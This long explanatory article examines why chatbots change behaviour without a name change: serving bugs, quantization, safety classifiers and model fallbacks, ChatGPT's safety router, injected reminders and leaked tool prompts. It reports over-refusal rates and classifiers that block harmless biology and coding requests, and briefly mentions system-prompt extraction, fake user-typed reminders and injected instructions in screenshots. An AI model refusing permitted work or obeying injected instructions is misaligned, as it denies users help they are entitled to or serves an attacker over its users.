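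The same effect is visible in a commercial API. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply (*log probabilities*). The values kept fluctuating around an average. Besides batching, the researchers point to differences in hardware and software, since successive requests are likely to reach different GPUs.

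Load on a server can change a reply, as some users suspect, but this mechanism has no bias toward worse replies. "New York City", for example, is no worse an answer than "Queens, New York". Rounding is therefore a poor explanation for a chatbot that gives worse replies every evening for a month.

### Quantization

Providers can also round the weights themselves. This is *quantization*: storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory and usually runs faster. A model with 120 billion weights needs 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 60 gigabytes at 4 bits. In its simplest form, quantization replaces a weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

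ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Rounding a model's weights to the nearest 0.1 turns 0.337 into 0.3 and 0.352 into 0.4. Many of the rounding errors cancel out, but not all, and coarser steps generally do more damage. The model's name, prompt and version number can all stay the same when its weights are rounded.

OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights already quantized to about 4 bits, after training the model to work that way, so quantization does not always make a product worse than its developer intended. It becomes a problem when someone quantizes a model later without telling its users. Chauvin and colleagues say providers might do this to save money. Sanders denied that it happens in OpenAI's API, writing that the company uses no quantization that would change a model's weights after release.

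People often suspect quantization when a model seems to have declined. The suspicion is reasonable, but the symptoms rarely point to quantization alone, since weaker answers could equally come from lower reasoning effort. The best-documented decline of this kind had other causes.

### Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude was getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that these first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It found three unrelated bugs in its serving software, and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

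Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In principle, customers should get equivalent answers whichever chip or service handles the request. The community reaction described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) centers on how hard this is to achieve.

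| Problem | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own API | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and broken code | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 | None |
| Software lost the most probable token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | None |

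From August 5, Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version of the model that could take a context of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers greatly increased the number of these errors. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that they peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

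The percentages understate the effect on some users. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, later requests in the same conversation were likely to return to it. One user could therefore get repeated bad answers while a colleague using the same model saw nothing wrong. Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. A commenter named cyanf guessed that they used some form of compression or a shortcut in how the model processes earlier text in its context, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

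**Stray characters.** On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimization sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone writing in English might find a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. Neither cloud service had this problem.

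One fault affected the top-k step described above. Anthropic's software computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes moved part of the work to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying fault.

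That exposed another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the top tokens, and on TPUs this method occasionally returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the behavior could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. The same prompt might work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower, and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits.

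According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, Anthropic rolled back the code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not managed to reproduce the bug there.

Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a model that occasionally picks a bad token can still reach the right answer on a test. The evaluations were also noisy, which made a small drop hard to see. Privacy rules kept engineers from freely reading the conversations that had gone wrong unless users submitted them as feedback. As The Decoder reported, the symptoms differed by platform and model, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. Anthropic had a record of the August 29 change, but nobody at first connected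 it with the rise in complaints. By the time it published the postmortem, the company had developed more sensitive evaluations, and it said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

Anthropic's public account changed as it learned more. In an early September notice quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, Anthropic reported that the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that its impact increased from August 29. That wording gave readers little reason to expect a share as high as 16%, even for an hour. Anthropic's status entry for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it as resolved on September 17, but FAUN.dev dates the last routing fix, on Bedrock, to September 18.

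The account is credible because it is specific, embarrassing to the provider, and consistent with the symptoms users had reported, though it does not prove that every complaint that summer had one of these causes. It shows that a provider can lower a model's quality for weeks without intending to or knowing it. A changelog could not have recorded the drop in quality in August, but it could have recorded the routing change that made it worse.

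### The same weights at different hosts

The effect of serving software is easier to see with open-weight models, because many companies run copies of the same model. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of competition math problems at different hosts, requesting high reasoning effort each time. Several hosts scored 93.3%. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80%, and one small host 36.7%.

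A Microsoft engineer soon explained the Azure result, as Willison reported that month. Azure was using an old version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. Customers who asked for high effort got medium, with no error message. Microsoft fixed the problem within days. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that Azure had quantized the model.

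A math test exaggerates such differences, since long reasoning helps more there than in casual conversation. Still, a gap of 13 points between large, reputable hosts is bigger than the gap between many models and their successors. Comparing hosts once is also not enough, because their behavior can change later. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes at several of them.

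### Telling them apart by their symptoms

Azure's case is a warning against diagnosing from one symptom. Several together can narrow the possibilities.

| What to check | Lower reasoning effort | Changed sampling | Serving bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before the answer | Shorter, mainly on hard questions | About the same | Often the same |
| Typical mistakes | Skipped steps and checks; simple questions still fine | Odd words, or replies that are all alike | Stray characters, broken code, sudden lapses |
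| Asking again | The same kind of shallow answer | More or less variety than before | A good reply one time and a bad one the next |
| Who has the problem | Everyone on that setting | Everyone on that model or product | People on particular servers, chips or clouds |

Response time is the easiest thing to measure and to misread, because a shorter wait can mean either less reasoning or faster generation. In *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that Heavy thinking on similar tasks had dropped from 30 minutes to between 10 and 15, and wondered which had happened. The same user had seen text speed rise from 4 to 14 tokens per second, enough to cut the time for 6,000 tokens from 25 minutes to about 7. OpenAI's February note lists no change to Heavy.

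ChatGPT shows users how long a model spent thinking but not how many thinking tokens it used, so they can't tell whether a shorter time reflects less reasoning or a faster server. OpenAI's API reports the token count with each reply, which lets developers distinguish the two.

Where an API provides log probabilities, they can help identify changes to sampling. Chauvin and colleagues define them at a temperature of 1, before the random draw, so changing the temperature does not affect them. If replies become more varied while the log probabilities keep fluctuating around the same average, sampling is the likely cause. If the average moves and stays at its new level, the cause is in the serving software, the weights or the text that the model receives.

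## Safety classifiers, moderation filters and switches to another model

A chatbot can also refuse a question, or answer it in an unfamiliar tone, because a classifier intervened. The model the user chose may not have changed, and may never have received the question.

### How a threshold works

A classifier might score a message or reply from 0 (almost certainly harmless) to 1 (almost certainly harmful). If the score reaches a *threshold* set by the provider, the system blocks the message or reply, shows a warning, switches to another model or adds an instruction to the context.

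Suppose a provider lowers its safety classifier's refusal threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. A question that scores 0.8 would then be refused instead of answered, even though the system prompt and the weights are the same.

The example below uses invented numbers. Of one million messages, 0.1% are harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful messages and 999,000 harmless ones.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
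|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 800 (80%) | 900 (90%) |
| Harmful messages missed | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,998 (0.2%) | 4,995 (0.5%) |
| Harmless share of all flagged messages | 71% | 85% |

The stricter threshold catches 100 more harmful messages but also flags 2,997 more harmless ones, or about 30 for each additional harmful message caught. That could be reasonable if the harm is a biological weapon but excessive if it is bad language. Under either threshold, most flagged messages are harmless because harmful ones are so rare.

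Small rates per message also add up over a conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n messages is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 20 messages, this is about 4% with the looser threshold and 10% with the stricter one. Real errors aren't independent, because they fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect, such as virologists and security engineers. Most other users rarely encounter one.

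A provider can also retrain the classifier, which may reduce both the harmless content it blocks and the harmful content it misses. An outsider who notices fewer refusals can't tell whether the classifier has improved or the provider has become more lenient.

Some systems use two classifiers in sequence to save computing power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes such a system for cybersecurity. A small classifier called a *probe* screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks them. Anthropic trains the probe for a particular model, so a release with new weights also brings a new filter.

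### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI began using classifiers to switch models in emotional conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in late August, had referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. The router that already chose between fast models and reasoning models would make the switch. OpenAI said that reasoning models spend more time on the context of a message and that, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

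The post did not give a starting date or name a special model. On September 27, a user on X published technical data from ChatGPT showing that some replies came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not documented. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the pseudonymous user Lex (2025), examined 48 logged exchanges and argued that almost any show of emotion could cause a switch. In one pair of requests, a plain instruction to shorten the last reply went to GPT-5, while a similar one that began by praising the chatbot and called it by a pet name went to the safety model.

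Lex's logs are good evidence that the switch existed, because the model's name appears in the data, but much weaker evidence of what triggered it. All the exchanges came from one set of tests with one persona, and Lex used a language model to analyze them. The two requests differed in several ways, and OpenAI's router also uses the rest of the conversation to choose a model.

Lex also accused OpenAI of contradicting its own announcement. This accusation is overstated, because the announcement referred to "some sensitive conversations" and mentioned acute distress only as an example. Still, few readers would have expected a compliment to count as sensitive.

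Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the system switched models temporarily, message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. A longer version of the post in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout.

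Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. It also works poorly because the router chooses a model for each message. If someone gets an odd reply and asks which model is active, the router may send that question to a different model from the one that wrote the reply.

Many paying subscribers were furious. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off and had no clear sign of when it happened. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported that critics called the system patronizing and said it conflated child protection with restrictions on everyone. The Decoder also mentioned a second unlisted model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which users believed handled requests about possibly illegal acts.

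There is a reasonable case for switching models without asking first, because a person in crisis is unlikely to open a menu and pick the one with the best safety results. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't label the reply afterwards, and it is a weak reason to switch when a classifier has misjudged a cheerful message.

OpenAI changed the arrangement on October 3. According to the Model Release Notes, the company had trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognize distress and respond to it better. OpenAI wrote that the model now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, but gave no figures. The router would therefore send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning.

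A person who used GPT-4o to talk about a bereavement could therefore have received replies from GPT-4o in early September, a safety model at the end of the month and GPT-5 Instant in October, with GPT-4o selected in the menu throughout. The Model Release Notes did not mention safety routing until the October 3 entry, which announced that OpenAI was revising it.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made switching to another model a central part of a product when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

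In its launch post, Anthropic said that classifiers would flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means using one model's output to train a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer these requests instead, and Anthropic would tell users each time. Anthropic calls this switch a *fallback*. It reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that some flagged requests would be harmless.

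Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it blocked nearly everything at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch caused a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, but one question asked twice is not enough evidence to show that it did.

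*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the trade-off. It argues that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all the time. This is persuasive for someone who rarely triggers the classifiers, but less so for a biologist, who at launch would have received Opus for most professional questions anyway.

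### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic had a fourth safeguard at launch, and it worked differently. It targeted people trying to develop advanced language models, for example by building the systems that train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage from the system card, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Fable 5 would not hand such requests to another model. Anthropic would instead make its answers less effective, without telling the user, by one of several methods:

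- changing the prompt
- applying *steering vectors*, which are numbers added to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction
- using *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest alone.

Each of these would have changed the replies while the product's name stayed the same. Anthropic did disclose the practice, on page 13 of a very long document, but users could not have known when it applied. A poor answer about training software might have been deliberate or an ordinary mistake. This would have affected harmless research too, because a researcher measuring Fable 5's skill in this area could not have known whether Anthropic had weakened the answers.

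Anthropic backed down on the evening of June 10 after a fierce reaction. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for its limits, so it has to be robust. Anthropic had believed that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It now called this choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

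Visibility had a drawback. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A false positive is still easier to deal with when the user is notified, because they then know to rephrase the problem for a colleague or try another product.

### What a user or developer sees

In the Claude apps, a notice explains the switch and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A user who overlooks the notice may therefore blame Fable for weaker answers from Opus. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

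The classifiers check everything the model receives, including memory, files, search results and material from connected services, so a document the user attached earlier can cause a fallback even when the question is harmless. This may look random to the user, especially if a colleague asks the same question without the document and gets an answer from Fable.

For developers, by contrast, the API blocks a flagged Fable 5 request by default and returns a reason, according to Anthropic's documents. Developers have to set up a fallback to another model if they want one. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) instead reported that the API falls back automatically, including for Fable 5. The response to a blocked request carries the code 200, which normally means success in web software, so a program that checks only for error codes may treat the request as finished and show its user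 an empty or incomplete answer.

Fallbacks also complicate testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test questions or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. An overall score for Fable 5 could therefore combine the work of two models. In cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 does almost all of that work. Anthropic's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 test runs in one set on exploiting software flaws. The company concluded that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and did not report separate results for Fable 5.

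### Changes after the launch

Anthropic has changed Fable's safeguards several times, and made three of the changes below without changing the model's name.

| Date in 2026 | Model name | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 10 | Fable 5 | Anthropic announced that the hidden safeguard would become a visible fallback |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | New cybersecurity classifier; more false alarms in routine coding |
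| August 6 | Fable 5 | Retrained biology classifier; about 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A programmer who used Fable 5 in early June and again in July could have found it noticeably worse for such work, even if Anthropic had not changed the model's weights.

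In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should flag. They added detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology became much less likely to cause a switch to another model, though questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still caused one.

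Anthropic deployed this version first in its own apps and API, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and other services to follow. For a while, the same biology question to Fable 5 could be answered on one service and blocked on another. The fallback model for biology requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, by August. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, though this happens less often than with Fable 5.

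The later figures are harder to interpret. When Fable 5.1 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Anthropic had given the same figure for the August update to Fable 5, so this is probably the same improvement announced again. Two separate cuts of 85% would have left only about 2% of the original fallbacks.

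*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the 55% reduction in blocked requests for Fable 5.2, along with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards were as strong as before. Both can be true if the classifiers have become more accurate, but a looser threshold could also explain the reduction. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring, on the same test, the share of harmful requests that each version catches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable 5.2 keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and still shares its underlying model with Mythos.

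### Published over-refusal rates

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request. Anthropic measures it with prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The June 2026 system card gives the following results.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude app (claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | Not offered |
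| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.01% | Not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% |

Fable 5 has the same weights in the API and the app, yet it refused about one harmless prompt in 10,000 in the API and one in 200 in the app. The app's system prompt is a likely cause, though Anthropic notes that classifier settings also vary between products. As in the invented example, the extra refusals came with some gain in safety. On a matching set of harmful prompts, the share of replies that gave harmful help was about 3.1% in the API and 1.5% in the app.

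Fable can have a reputation for strict filters and still refuse few harmless prompts on this test, because the test doesn't measure what annoyed people. Its prompts come from areas of Anthropic's usage policy, such as violence and self-harm, so they may include little routine debugging or school biology. It also counts refusals, and a question that goes to Opus 4.8 normally gets an answer, so the test would not count it. The figure of under 5% of sessions includes fallbacks, but it also includes justified ones and is measured by session, not by request. Neither number gives the false-positive rate of Fable's classifiers, which is the share of harmless requests that they flag.

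Anthropic has published one hint about its classifiers' false-positive rates. When a classifier blocks a request before a reply begins, the company charges for the request only if the subject is biology, distillation or the development of language models. Anthropic says these categories have the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity, the other main category, must therefore have a higher rate, which fits the complaints from programmers.

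An overall rate can also hide differences between subjects. In the app, Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless prompts overall than Fable 5, but on harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.03% and Fable 5 refused 0.45%. The Fable 5 figure has a margin of error of 0.34 percentage points, so the true gap could be small.

These results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic warns in the card that it updates system prompts and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models, and calls the Fable 5 results a snapshot from early June 2026. It replaced the cybersecurity classifier within a month and the biology classifier within two months.

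### Usage limits and retired models

Some switches are unrelated to safety. For example, ChatGPT moves paying users from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit. In a note of March 18, 2026, OpenAI described this as a way to keep access to reasoning during heavy use, which is fair, since users might otherwise get no answer. OpenAI didn't say in the note whether ChatGPT tells users when the switch happens.

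OpenAI handled the same problem differently in Codex. In late 2025 it introduced a smaller model, GPT-5-Codex-Mini, which allows up to four times as much use within a subscription. Codex offers to switch to it when a user reaches 90% of a five-hour usage limit. Because the user can accept or decline the switch, they know which model does the remaining work.

A conversation can also switch to another model when the company retires the one it was using. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. For example, the next reply in an old GPT-5.1 Instant conversation came from GPT-5.3 Instant.

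When a switch to another model happens, and to whom, can help identify its cause. A switch caused by a usage limit should start after heavy use and end when the limit resets, whatever the subject of the conversation. A safety switch should depend on the content of the conversation, and a switch caused by a model's retirement should affect all of that model's users from the same date.

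## Tool definitions and instructions added during a conversation

A chatbot can also behave differently because the provider has changed its tool definitions or injected instructions, most of which users never see.

### How a tool definition works

A tool definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of *parameters*, the values that the model has to supply. Here is an invented one:

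```
name: recipe_search
description: Searches a database of tested recipes.
             Use it when the user names a specific dish.
parameters:  query (text, required)
             max_minutes (number, optional)
```

To run a search, the model writes a structured request, such as recipe_search with the query "egg fried rice". The provider's software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then continues its reply. The model decides whether to make a request based mostly on the tool's definition and its own training, so the description in the definition works as an instruction.

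Suppose the provider replaces "Use it when the user names a specific dish" with "Use it for any cooking question, but first ask how much time the user has."

If a user asks what to make with leftover rice, without naming a dish, the model under the old wording would probably suggest fried rice at once, from what it learned in training. Under the new wording, it would ask how long the user wants to spend and then recommend recipes from the database. If the provider also added "Link to recipes instead of writing out the steps", the model would start declining requests to write out the steps, which it used to fulfil.

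The effect of a published rule can depend on unpublished tools. In its prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to resolve an ambiguity with a suitable tool, if it has one, before asking the user. When asked "Will it rain this afternoon?", Claude might therefore give a forecast if it has a tool for finding the user's location, and otherwise ask where the user is.

### What the unpublished definitions contain

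The fullest account of Claude's tool instructions comes from a leak. In May 2025 Anthropic published the core prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Pliny, who collects system prompts, posted a longer copy. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) covers the parts Anthropic left out. The instructions for web search alone were 6,471 tokens long.

Under these instructions, Claude was to search for recent or fast-changing information. If it was unclear whether to search, Claude was to answer first and then offer to search. Complex questions with words such as "deep dive" or "comprehensive" required at least five tool calls. Someone who asked for a "comprehensive comparison" could therefore get a much longer search than someone who asked Claude to compare the same things, and could not have learned why from the published prompt.

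The leaked text also limited Claude to one quotation per response, of fewer than 15 words, and banned song lyrics, even if they turned up in search results. A ban on lyrics appeared in the published prompt for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that music publishers were suing Anthropic. The lawsuit may explain why Anthropic put the ban in the core prompt, but the ban had been in use at least 15 months before it appeared in the published archive.

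This leaked copy comes from one session, and Anthropic did not confirm it, but its length and detail make it hard to dismiss as an invention. It was also wrong in places about Claude's abilities. According to it, *artifacts*, the small web apps that Claude can build, could use only the code libraries it listed, but Willison knew of another that worked. Claude might therefore have told users it couldn't do something that it could.

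In April 2026, Willison asked Opus 4.7 for an exact copy of its tool descriptions (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). The reply covered 23 tools, including web_search, weather_fetch and recipe_display_v0. Willison believed that the list had not changed since Opus 4.6, but a stable list of names is no evidence that the descriptions are stable. The invented edit above, for example, changed what the assistant did without changing the tool's name.

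Breunig (2026) compared leaked system prompts in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and found an edit to the instructions for using tools. For Fable 5, Anthropic had suggested one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, it replaced the numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as needed "and no more." Breunig guesses that Claude had been following the numbers too literally. The edit's effect is hard to isolate because Anthropic released a new model at the same time. But Anthropic could make a similar edit between releases, and its archive would not record it because the archive leaves out the prompts for chats with web search on.

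### Tools that load only when the model looks for them

Tool definitions take up space in the context, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. Fifty definitions of 400 tokens each would use 20,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. One solution is *deferred tools*, where the software leaves most definitions out at first and gives the model a tool for finding them. When the model searches for "calendar", for example, the software adds the matching definitions to the context.

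The Claude apps appear to work this way. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to call a tool named tool_search before concluding that it can't reach the user's calendar, files, location or past conversations.

Two people with the same core prompt and the same connected calendar can get different answers to "Am I free on Friday?" In one chat, the model searches for a calendar tool, finds it and checks. In the other, it replies without searching that it has no access to calendars. Anthropic added a rule against this mistake, so Claude had probably been making it. Willison remarked in 2025 that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do wrong.

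Deferral also makes a model's list of its own tools less reliable. A list given at the start of a chat may leave out tools the model hasn't yet searched for, so Willison's list of 23 may be incomplete.

### Instructions inserted partway through

A provider can add instructions to a conversation when a classifier flags a message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this "response steering". If a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, Anthropic's software can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt. The selected model still writes the reply, which looks like any other, so steering is harder to recognize than a block or a switch to another model.

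Developers can also insert system instructions into the middle of a conversation, which Anthropic began to allow on May 28, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform* release notes. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* gives a technical reason for putting new text there. Servers cache their calculations for the beginning of a conversation and reuse them for each new message. Editing the system prompt at the top makes the cached calculations unusable, but adding text lower down does not. Developers can also change which tools are available partway through, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*. So a company other than Anthropic might give a chatbot built on Claude a new ability, or remove one, between two messages.

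Anthropic's published prompts name six types of reminder that its software may send to Claude: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder (presumably for intellectual property) and long_conversation_reminder. A classifier or "some other condition" triggers them. The list is the same in the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 and in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of a page that gives the prompt in English. The prompts do not include the wording of the reminders or the exact conditions for sending them, so Anthropic could change either without changing the list.

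In the prompts, Anthropic commits to never sending a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions, partly because users can type fake reminders into their own messages. If Anthropic keeps this commitment, a reminder could explain why Claude suddenly became stricter during a chat, but not why it became more permissive.

Anthropic's developer documentation covers some of the text it adds to conversations. With Sonnet 4.6 and a few other models, Anthropic adds a line after each tool call, inside a system_warning tag, that gives the number of tokens used and remaining. When Claude operates a computer through screenshots, Anthropic runs classifiers that check the screenshots for malicious instructions and, if they find any, steer Claude to ask the user before it acts. Developers can opt out of these classifiers.

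A line about remaining tokens may affect a chatbot's behavior. danyuchn (2026), a blogger, describes users whose Claude sessions began to give shorter answers and stop in the middle of tasks, supposedly because tokens were running low. The log files on their computers contained a line with a count of 40,000 remaining tokens. According to danyuchn, this number was fixed and unrelated to actual use. The logs are good evidence that the line was there, but not that it caused every early stop.

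xAI has gone further than Anthropic in publishing this kind of text, at least once. In July 2025 it put on GitHub an edit to a file named grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8, which, judging by the name, its software adds at each turn of a conversation. The edit was meant to stop Grok from searching the web to find out who it was.

### The long-conversation reminder

In 2025 many Claude users noticed that its tone changed partway through long chats. The cause was a block of text that Anthropic's software attached to the end of the user's own message. Copies that users posted run to a little over 500 words. In them, Anthropic instructed Claude to:

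- avoid opening with praise for a question or idea, and mostly avoid emojis
- evaluate theories and claims critically instead of agreeing automatically
- watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, and raise any concerns openly
- give honest feedback even if it was unwelcome
- step out of a roleplay if the user seemed confused about what Claude was.

Anthropic did not publish how long a conversation had to be before the reminder appeared. The chat itself did not show the reminder's text, but users read it in Claude's displayed thinking, which sometimes repeated it.

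*The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion article by Fitzgerald in UX Magazine, collects complaints about the reminders. Fitzgerald writes that Claude changed from a collaborator into a critic, and that the reminder appeared several times while he was discussing it with Claude. He quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. People who had been developing an idea for hours felt that Claude had begun to treat them as if they might be ill. Fitzgerald argues that the reminders caused psychological harm, but his evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how many people experienced this.

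Each instruction is reasonable by itself, and someone who is losing touch with reality after hours of chat needs a chatbot that will disagree. But the reminder's length and position probably strengthened its effect. If a user typed ten words, the reminder made up about 98% of the text in that message. A model that had been friendly for 50 messages then received 500 words of new instructions about flaws, flattery and psychosis directly before its reply.

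According to Anthropic's published prompts, the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that models become less accurate as the context grows, so the problem is real. The explanation also fits part of the reminder's text, because the passages on flattery and self-destructive behavior match the Claude 4 system prompt of May 2025 almost word for word. Under the published prompt, Claude should "continue normally" when the reminder is irrelevant, but the complaints suggest that it often didn't in 2025.

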